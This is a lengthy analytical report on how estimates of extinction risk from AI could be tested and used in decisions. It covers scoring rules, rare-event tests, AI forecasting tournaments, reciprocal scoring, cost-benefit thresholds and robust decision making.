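The table compares the two designs. Its sample sizes were calculated for this report and do not come from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better, the number of questions must be about 2.7 times the variance of the difference between the two scores, divided by the square of the gap.

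| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap per question | e²/4 | e³/3 |
| Variance of the difference, separate questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions each must answer, separate questions | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Variance of the difference, same questions | e²/4 | e⁴/3 |
| Questions needed, same questions | 11/e², about 108,000 | 8/e², about 81,000 |
| Of these, questions with a true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

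If F and G answer the same questions, the number needed falls from billions or trillions to about 100,000. Only about a thousand of those matter, because F and G agree on all the others, so an organiser could ask only about events with probabilities below 1%. About five of a thousand such events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. With so few events, the figures in the table are approximate, but they are not wrong by a factor of thousands.

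Real forecasters also disagree about ordinary questions, which brings back much of the noise. Suppose F and G each missed the true probability by about five percentage points, in random directions, on every question except those about rare events. Detecting the effect of G's floor in their overall Brier scores would then take about 80 billion shared questions. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about overall scores, such as those that rank people on forecasting websites. But anyone can still detect the overestimate by separately examining the questions on which a forecaster said 1% or less.

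### How many rare events a test needs

A simpler test needs only one forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 299 independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the probability of this result would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the forecasts were too high. The same calculation works for other probabilities.

| Stated probability | Independent events, none occurring, needed to reject it |
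|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

This test is good at catching large exaggerations. If a forecaster says 1% when the truth is one in a million, almost certainly none of 299 such events will happen, which will reveal the error. The test would usually miss G's exaggeration, because the events G puts at 1% have a true probability of 0.5% on average, and there is only a 22% chance that none of 299 such events happens. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about forecasters who are wrong by orders of magnitude, but their thought experiment measures how hard it is to catch one who is wrong by a factor of about two.

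The events have to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. If a forecaster gives each of 299 banks a 1% chance of failing this year, they may all survive because there was no financial crisis, and their survival is then little more evidence than a single event would provide. The first and third rows of the table also show the limits of statistics in the dispute about AI. If none of 99 events comparable to extinction from AI occurred, that would be enough to reject the experts' median of 3%, but nobody can collect 99 such events.

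Underestimates are much easier to catch than overestimates. If someone gives an event one chance in a million and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is 13.8. If they give it 1% and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster with only a rough idea of a probability should report the high end of the range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that scoring rules reward reporting the mean. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally plausible should say about 0.5%. That is half the high figure and 5,000 times the low one, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability this person's beliefs imply.

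### Whether AI can supply the forecasts

Making a thousand careful forecasts of rare events would be a lot of work for a person, and existing comparisons between people and AI systems use far fewer questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes comparisons that used between 100 and 300 questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, finds only 48 questions in one Metaculus series that allow a comparison with people. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 300 questions would include only about three with a probability below 1%.

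AI systems can answer far more questions than people can. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, includes a survey of the makers of forecasting programs in an autumn 2025 tournament. The 15 most successful makers spent about $1.40 per question, and the less successful half of the prizewinners spent about $0.50. At those prices, a thousand forecasts would cost $500 to $1,400, and three million would cost $1.5 million to $4.2 million.

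Programs can also produce the questions. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws half its questions automatically from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Researchers could use the same method to ask thousands of times whether a company's shares will lose a fifth of their value within a week. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses only questions whose outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are submitted, so no model can have read the answer.

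Forecasts about past events could be scored immediately, but a language model's training data may already include the outcomes. Instructing the model to ignore them doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to answer as if an outcome were unknown. The problem would be especially serious for rare events, because a model whose training data showed that none of them had happened could give each a probability of one in ten thousand and appear very well calibrated.

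People disagree about how good the programs are. In 2024 superforecasters were more accurate than the best models on ForecastBench. The two groups are now probably level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts two years ago and answered completely different questions from today's models. He writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the thought experiment about F and G shows why his objection matters. When two forecasters answer different questions, it takes many more questions to tell which is more accurate, and the result depends on how well the organisers adjust for difficulty.

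Metaculus has asked human forecasters and AI programs the same questions. Its team of professional forecasters scored better than a team of the best programs in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although in one quarter the difference could have been due to chance. In a more recent Metaculus contest of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a program came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat because luck plays such a large part.

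A more important problem for research on rare events is that many successful programs behave like G. In the autumn 2025 survey, 38% of the prizewinners had set a minimum and maximum for their program's forecasts. The practice was more common among the top 15 (47%) than in the bottom half of the winners (29%). Entrants probably set these limits because a program sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news. One wrong answer given with near certainty can then lose more points than a whole season of good forecasts gained, while an extreme forecast that turns out right gains few extra points.

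It can therefore be reasonable to set a floor of 1% on a program's forecasts. If the program misreads one question in a hundred, a forecast of one in a million is hardly justified. But a forecast of 1% then reflects the program's unreliability more than the event's probability. The same may be true of a person who gives 1% for extinction from AI because her reasoning could be wrong in some way she hasn't thought of. To study very low probabilities, researchers would have to run contests made up of rare events, where a floor of 1% lowers a forecaster's score.

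Researchers can already check such estimates directly in one field, the study of language models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so researchers can measure how often it produces a harmful output by running it repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looked for queries likely to make a model produce particular harmful outputs. The researchers took random samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, which would contain fewer than one such query on average. They forecast how common these queries would be in use and compared the forecasts with the true frequency. They repeated this for 1,000 samples on each of 19 substances, and report that they could forecast especially bad queries without seeing any in the sample.

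*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare outputs instead. Both studies show that researchers can measure accuracy at very low probabilities when they can repeat the process that produces the event. In the first study, the researchers also drew their samples from the same source as the queries they were forecasting. Nobody can repeat the arrival of powerful AI or sample it in advance.

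### Whether the skill carries over

If a forecaster passed a test of several thousand rare events involving storms, share prices and company failures, her record would show that she can tell a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance. It would also make it less likely that she says 1% about AI only because she can't think of a smaller number, as some members of the public may have done in the 2022 survey. However, it would not show that she knows whether people can control a superintelligent AI. Using questions because they are easy to collect makes this problem worse. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes current tests for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

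The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether accuracy carries over from short-range questions to long-range ones. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions, on AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2025. They include the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

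| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

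Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extrapolating current trends. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating trends.

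In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives weight to the estimates of extinction risk should use the superforecasters' figures, because earlier research had found that experts are worse forecasters. In this tournament, the experts were no worse overall and were better on AI, which weakens that argument. The results also weaken any low estimate that relied on slow AI progress, but they don't establish that 3% is a better estimate than 0.38%, because results about AI progress aren't direct evidence of whether AI will kill everyone.

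The organisers also compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so in this sample accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. With 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which would pull the correlations towards zero even if skill and beliefs were related. The result therefore doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant, but neither side can currently claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

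More outcomes will be known in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. But the superforecasters have not been the more cautious group on every question about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a later survey, their median date for AI systems to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. If the Forecasting Research Institute is right that parity has probably arrived in 2026, both groups may again have underestimated the speed of progress. The institute's extrapolation of the trend, published in October 2025, pointed to November 2026.

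Few track records exist for longer-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, investigated the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a separate study. It found the results hard to learn from, partly because the forecasts were too vague to check. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which discusses this research, notes that superforecasters' accuracy might decline fairly slowly as the horizon lengthens, but this is an extrapolation from questions with much shorter horizons.

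The best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give the forecasters a chance to do well, since borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and often for reasons that specialists know about. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

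On nuclear proliferation, specialists were more accurate than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also did better than a method that used the overall frequency of change as its forecast, even though that method relied on frequencies nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people can have some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, but expertise helped with one subject in world politics and not with a closely related one. Extinction from AI differs from both subjects much more than they differ from each other.

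A high rate of correct forecasts can be misleading when events are rare. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that as events become rarer, the usual measure of accuracy comes to reflect only how well someone recognises non-events. In the proliferation study, specialists were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, and non-specialists in 94%. According to the study's counts, someone who always answered "no" would have been right on 92% of the specialists' questions and 94% of the non-specialists'. The non-specialists' high figure is therefore almost entirely due to the rarity of the events.

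The study also can't show whether anyone distinguishes a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round down to zero if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%. As a result, 65% of judgements were zero. Tetlock and colleagues regret using this scale and recommend a continuous one for future work.

They also had one question about a catastrophic event. In 1997, participants estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The specialists put it at 11% on average, and the others at 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, though they would have scored worse if someone had. Someone who had found the two figures equally credible should now favour the specialists' figure by only 52 to 48. For the period to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and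 42%, so even trusting the specialists completely would hardly change the estimate.

Tetlock and colleagues found one test that doesn't require waiting for outcomes. It checks whether a person's forecasts for different periods are consistent. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%. The proliferation specialists' forecasts came closest to the correct formula. This test can expose careless estimates, but consistent forecasts can still be based on the wrong yearly risk.

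The nuclear question also led Tetlock and colleagues to recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, because it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then happens. A forecaster who cares more about avoiding a disastrous score than about her average might exaggerate a risk, even though the rule doesn't reward exaggeration.

### Scoring forecasts by other forecasts

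The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two independent groups, and asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If people expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, their best strategy is to work hard and report what they find.

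Forecasters who are rewarded for giving the same answer can succeed without careful work. Three people might estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they all choose the same one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that everyone knows at least one participant always works hard, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

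The last assumption is hard to accept for extinction from AI. The tournament's AI experts still disagreed widely after months of work on the question. To predict the median of such a group, a forecaster has to know what kind of people are in it, and studying AI further may not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth on this question. Future participants could also aim for the medians published in 2022.

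Private information causes another problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will predict that group's median better by ignoring what they know. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams usually find the relevant facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This reasoning works for an article in an obscure language, but not for something that only the staff of an AI company can see.

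They also consider whether forecasters might adjust their answers because they expect the others to be biased. They think this is unlikely when everyone has a strong record, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of questions. But those questions had answers within a few years. The defence therefore assumes that the skill carries over to questions that don't resolve that soon, and whether it does is what people most want reciprocal scoring to help them find out.

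Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies, published as a preprint without peer review. In the first, they randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In the second study, skilled forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The forecasters converged on recommendations that, according to the researchers, look sensible in hindsight.

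The first study shows that people try as hard to predict each other as to predict events, at least when evidence about the events is available, but it can't show what happens when there is little evidence. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues allow that the gains in information from such methods might be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but argue that even this would save many lives. Estimates for 2100 lie far beyond that period. If the next tournament's estimates are closer together than those of 2022, the organisers will have to work out whether the participants learned something about AI or read the earlier results.

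## When a decision depends on the number

An official who is deciding whether to pay for protection against a catastrophe can work out how likely the catastrophe has to be for the protection to be worth its cost. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, L the loss it would cause, and r the fraction of the risk that the policy removes. The policy then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. If it costs C, it is worth adopting when prL is greater than C, or in other words when

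p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The official doesn't have to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below the threshold.

In an invented case, extinction from AI counts as a loss of $50 trillion and a policy removes one tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $50 billion, the threshold is 1%. The experts' median of 3% from the 2022 tournament is above this and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it, so the official's decision depends on which group she believes. If the policy costs $5 billion, the threshold is 0.1%, and she should adopt it whichever group is right. At $200 billion the threshold is 4%, and she should reject it on either estimate. The disagreement therefore affects her decision only if the policy costs between $19 billion and $150 billion.

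### What the policy would achieve

Because the formula multiplies p by r, overestimating r tenfold has the same effect as overestimating p tenfold. The table shows how the decision about the $50 billion policy changes with r.

| Fraction of the risk removed | Threshold | If p is 0.38% | If p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.2% | Adopt | Adopt |
| One tenth | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| One hundredth | 10% | Reject | Reject |

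For AI, r is at least as uncertain as p. There are no past cases from which to estimate how much of the extinction risk licensing AI models would remove. The medians from 2022 don't help either. Ada and Bill both answered 3%, but r was ten elevenths for Ada and zero for Bill.

A policy can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, or some other risk. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the example of nuclear disarmament, which might make a major war less destructive but also more likely. Nuclear power could slow global warming while helping more countries to obtain nuclear weapons. Restricting AI could prevent a loss of control but also deprive people of technology that would protect them from other catastrophes. In such cases, part of C is itself a probability multiplied by a loss, and the official needs estimates of both risks.

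### When a better estimate is worth having

The official needs a more precise probability only if the plausible range includes values on both sides of the threshold. This leads to a definition of the value of information for a decision, which is how much she can expect an answer to improve her choice. (In forecasting studies, the same term usually refers to how much an answer would change someone's belief.)

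Suppose she considers the two medians equally likely to be right. Her own probability is then 1.69%, so she adopts the $50 billion policy and expects a net benefit of $34.5 billion. If she first learned that the 3% median was right, she would still adopt the policy. If she learned that the 0.38% median was right, she would reject it and save $31 billion, because she would otherwise have paid $50 billion to prevent an expected loss of $19 billion. She gives this a 50% chance, so learning which median is right is worth $15.5 billion to her. It is worth nothing for the $5 billion policy, which she would adopt in either case.

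Learning about r can be worth even more. Suppose the official is sure that p is 1.69%, but thinks the policy is equally likely to remove a fifth of the risk or none of it. Finding out which would give her a 50% chance of saving the full $50 billion, so it would be worth $25 billion. Some evidence about r may also be easier to get. Nobody can observe the probability of extinction, but a government can at least check whether a licensing law slows the spread of dangerous models.

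Some decisions don't require a probability. Baum gives the example of turning off the light when leaving a room. This saves money and may very slightly reduce the risk from global warming, so nobody needs to estimate the risk first. He makes the same point about policy in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, where he says that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is good however large or small the risk is. In the formula, C is zero or negative for such an action, and so is the threshold.

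Few government policies are this easy to justify, and Baum thinks numbers matter much more when someone has to divide scarce money or attention. A dollar spent on AI safety can't be spent on pandemics or poverty, so the threshold depends on how much good it would do there. A funder who has already paid for the cheapest and most effective projects must choose among projects close to the threshold, where differences between estimates matter most.

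### Very large losses

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". With eight billion people alive, the two probabilities imply 48 million and 1.2 billion expected deaths.

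The participant is right about any policy with a threshold below 1%, but some policies have higher thresholds. In the invented case, a halt to AI development that cost $5 trillion and removed half the risk would have a threshold of 20%. The remark also doesn't resolve the disagreement between the study's two groups. They estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' final median was 0.12%, well below 1%, and the worried group's was 20%.

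Narayanan and Kapoor also think a 1% risk would have drastic implications, but they see this as a reason for caution about the number. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they write that with billions of lives at stake, a government that believed in such a risk should spend orders of magnitude more on prevention and consider measures as severe as stopping AI development.

Whether 1% is enough to justify a halt depends on L. If L is $50 trillion, a halt that removed half of a 1% risk would prevent an expected loss of $250 billion, far less than the halt's $5 trillion cost. But $50 trillion is only about $6,000 for each person alive. If the official instead values each life at $1 million, L is $8,000 trillion and the threshold for the halt falls from 20% to 0.125%, which is below both medians from 2022. This change in L lowers the threshold by a factor of 160, whereas the two medians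 differ by a factor of eight.

L also varies with the size of the catastrophe. Taleb, Richman and colleagues argue in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that forecasting tournaments fit badly with the methods statisticians use for tail risks. Forecasters in a tournament might estimate the probability that more than a tenth of humanity dies, but the expected loss also depends on how many people would die if that happened.

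As L increases, the threshold approaches zero. Some people include in the loss everyone who might ever be born if humanity survived, which makes L enormous. If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any reduction in risk, however small, is worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires.

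Expected-value reasoning can fail when the stakes are infinite, as in Pascal's wager. If extinction is an infinite loss, a restriction on AI that makes extinction less likely has an infinite expected benefit. But if the restriction also has even a tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by delaying a defence against a pandemic, its expected harm is infinite too. Subtracting one infinity from another is undefined, so the calculation can't show which choice is better. If the loss is very large but finite, the calculation gives an answer, but that answer can depend on whether a probability is one in a trillion or one in ten trillion, which nobody can judge.

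*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A claimed probability of 3% is indeed not Pascalian, but the reply doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no one has given good support for that figure.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small probability can also be misleading because the person who calculated it may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

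P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

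A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish mistakes in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

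Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that one machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Anyone able to make the argument must live on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Two researchers pointed this out and corrected it after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

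For the larger collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss, as the official does to calculate her threshold. They assumed that a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed CERN's collider spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. When an estimate is that small, the chance that it is mistaken matters far more than the estimate itself.

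Ord and colleagues argue that the correction gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can be completely certain that dropping it won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

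The correction makes much less difference to estimates that are already substantial, unless the reader has serious doubts about the argument.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, then 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe | 50% chance of a flaw, then 1% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a million | 0.5% |
| 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.69% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

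The last column is closer to the situation with AI, where few people would be 99.9% sure of any argument. In that column, the correction raises the lower median and reduces the higher one. The results depend heavily on the 1% chance of catastrophe given a flaw, which is another untested judgement. If that chance were 2%, the correction would turn 0.38% into 1.19%, which is above the official's 1% threshold. Many of the 2022 forecasters may already have allowed for the chance that they were wrong, in which case applying the formula to their answers would count that chance twice.

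The formula is more useful for checking very low estimates. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is mistaken. The two claims are consistent only if the chance of extinction is at most one in 10,000 if the reasoning is mistaken. Someone who has never considered how likely extinction would be in that case has no good reason to give such a low estimate.

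### Using a range of probabilities

An official who can't defend any single probability still has to decide, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares her to the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. They didn't have large statistical trials to rely on either.

She could use a set of probabilities, such as all those from 0.38% to 3%, instead of a point estimate. Philosophers and statisticians call these imprecise probabilities. If the policy is worthwhile at every probability in the set, she adopts it. If it is worthwhile at only some of them, she needs a further rule, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. The table gives the most she would pay for a policy that removes a tenth of a $50 trillion risk.

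| Rule | Most the official would pay |
|---|---|
| Adopt the policy only if every probability in the range favours it | $19 billion |
| Use the average of the two ends, 1.69% | $84.5 billion |
| Make the largest possible regret as small as possible | $84.5 billion |
| Prepare for the highest probability in the range | $150 billion |

Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result the official could have achieved. If she adopts a $50 billion policy and the true probability is 0.38%, her regret is $31 billion. If she rejects it and the true probability is 3%, her regret is $100 billion. With only two options, minimising the larger regret leads to the same choice as using the average of the two probabilities, but with more options the two rules can differ.

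The first rule puts the burden of proof on people who want the policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor want for restrictions on AI. Preparing for the highest probability puts it on their opponents. Both rules give much influence to whoever sets the ends of the range. If the official extends her range to 12% to include more of the AI experts, the most she would pay when preparing for the highest probability rises to $600 billion. If she lets the range start at zero, she will pay nothing under the first rule. Changing an extreme estimate would affect the median of a large group much less.

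A stricter rule ignores probabilities and compares only the worst possible outcome of each option. The policy removes only a tenth of the risk, so extinction remains possible with or without it, and the worst outcome with the policy is extinction after spending $50 billion. An official who followed the rule would therefore save the money, which is a strange result.

People who recommend thinking about the worst case usually mean something less extreme than the worst case possible. Marks (2022) criticises governments for planning their asteroid defences according to the probability of impact, which leads them to concentrate on objects that could destroy a city. A planner could instead prepare for an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs. She would still have to explain why she wasn't preparing for one a hundred kilometres across, and the obvious reason is that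 such an impact is much less likely.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the future

People who can't agree on the probabilities may still agree on what to do. In the World Bank paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) recommend testing each policy under many different assumptions before discussing which assumptions are right. They contrast this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which everyone has to accept the assumptions first. A government might consider protecting New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes, which Kalra and colleagues estimate would cost $20 billion.

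| Assumptions | Benefit if the discount rate is 7% | Benefit if the discount rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Such a hurricane comes once in 500 years, with damage based on direct losses | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
| Climate change makes these floods five times as likely during this century | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| The same, with a fuller estimate of the damage | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |

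The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future. The protection is worth building under two of these six combinations and a waste of money under the other four. Kalra and colleagues point out that people who know which answer they want can argue for the assumptions that produce it.

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions in which it fails. A water agency in southern California used the method when some climate models projected wetter winters for its region and others projected drier ones. Analysts tested its plan in 200 simulated futures, and the costs were unacceptably high in 120 of them. The failures tended to occur when the climate was drier, less imported water was available and less rain reached the groundwater. The agency added more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced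 the number of failures to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

The analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range of conditions and didn't weight them by likelihood, so the 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. The agency could improve its plan without knowing those likelihoods, but it still had to decide whether to spend more to eliminate the last 25 failures, and that depended partly on how likely they were. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether the conditions in which a plan does badly are "sufficiently likely" to justify choosing a different one.

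Two of their other examples also rely on probabilities at the end. They compare three invented plans for managing a forest. Two have the same maximum regret, and one of these has a slightly lower average regret if all four scenarios are equally probable. For a real plan to regulate the water level of the Great Lakes, analysts first found which climates would cause unacceptable levels, then estimated how plausible those climates were. They gave ranges of probabilities, and board members could choose which sources of evidence to trust. Even the two best plans failed in some quite plausible climates, so the board also recommended a programme for adjusting the rules later.

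In these cases there is less to estimate. The board had to judge how plausible particular lake conditions were, and didn't need a complete forecast of the climate. Another method, info-gap analysis, measures how wrong an estimate can be before a decision stops being acceptable. If the official starts from the experts' 3%, she should still adopt the $50 billion policy unless the true probability is less than a third of that. The $5 billion policy would still be worth adopting if the experts' estimate were up to 30 times too high. *Forecasts and decisions* (Popper, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) suggests that forecasting and methods like these could benefit each other. For example, forecasters might estimate the chance of the specific conditions in which a plan fails.

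Robust decision making is harder to use for AI than for water. The Californian agency had models to calculate the costs of its plan in each of the 200 futures. Nobody has a comparable model of what a licensing law would do in a world with superintelligent AI, so an analyst would have to guess r separately for each future.

Some of Kalra and colleagues' advice, such as favouring decisions that people can reverse, doesn't need such a model. A city that bans building on land that may flood can lift the ban if the land proves safe, but once it has allowed houses there, it can't easily remove them. Similarly, a government can lift a restriction on publishing AI models, but nobody can recall a model that people have already copied. Kalra and colleagues say that the city should count reversibility as a benefit, but not that it should always ban building, because the ban has drawbacks too.

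Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, and they add that these should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Repairing leaking water pipes, one of Kalra and colleagues' examples, meets this standard because it saves water in any climate. But the standard excludes many sensible precautions. Copenhagen designed its drains for 70% more water than they carried at the time, because making them larger was cheap during construction and would be expensive later. If neither rainfall nor population grew, the extra capacity would be wasted.

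Requiring a policy to help when the risk is negligible also means choosing a range that starts near zero. The $5 billion policy passes if the range starts at 0.38%. If the range starts at zero, the policy fails unless it has benefits besides reducing the risk of catastrophe, and so does any other restriction, however high the range goes. To exclude zero, someone has to argue that the risk is at least 0.1%.

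## What an unvalidated model can legitimately be used for

One way to argue that a risk is at least 0.1% is to model how the catastrophe could happen. Nobody can check such a model against past cases, but it may still be useful for something other than prediction. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) discusses this problem in military planning. Hodges worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US armed forces using combat simulations that nobody could properly test.

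Hodges calls a model bad if it seems realistic enough to the analyst but conflicts with data, is grossly implausible in some respect, or is conjectural, meaning that data neither support nor contradict it. Models of extinction from AI are conjectural, so they are bad by this definition even if they turn out to be right.

Validating a model means showing that it represents its subject well enough for the study's purpose. Hodges thinks people concentrate on how well it represents the subject and forget the purpose. A model used for prediction has to predict successfully. He lists six other uses, each with its own standard.

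| Use | Example | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Software that shows where the Air Force's broken and usable parts are | It reads and displays the right numbers, or people start to record better data |
| Part of an automatic management system | Controlling how many cars enter a motorway | The system performs well |
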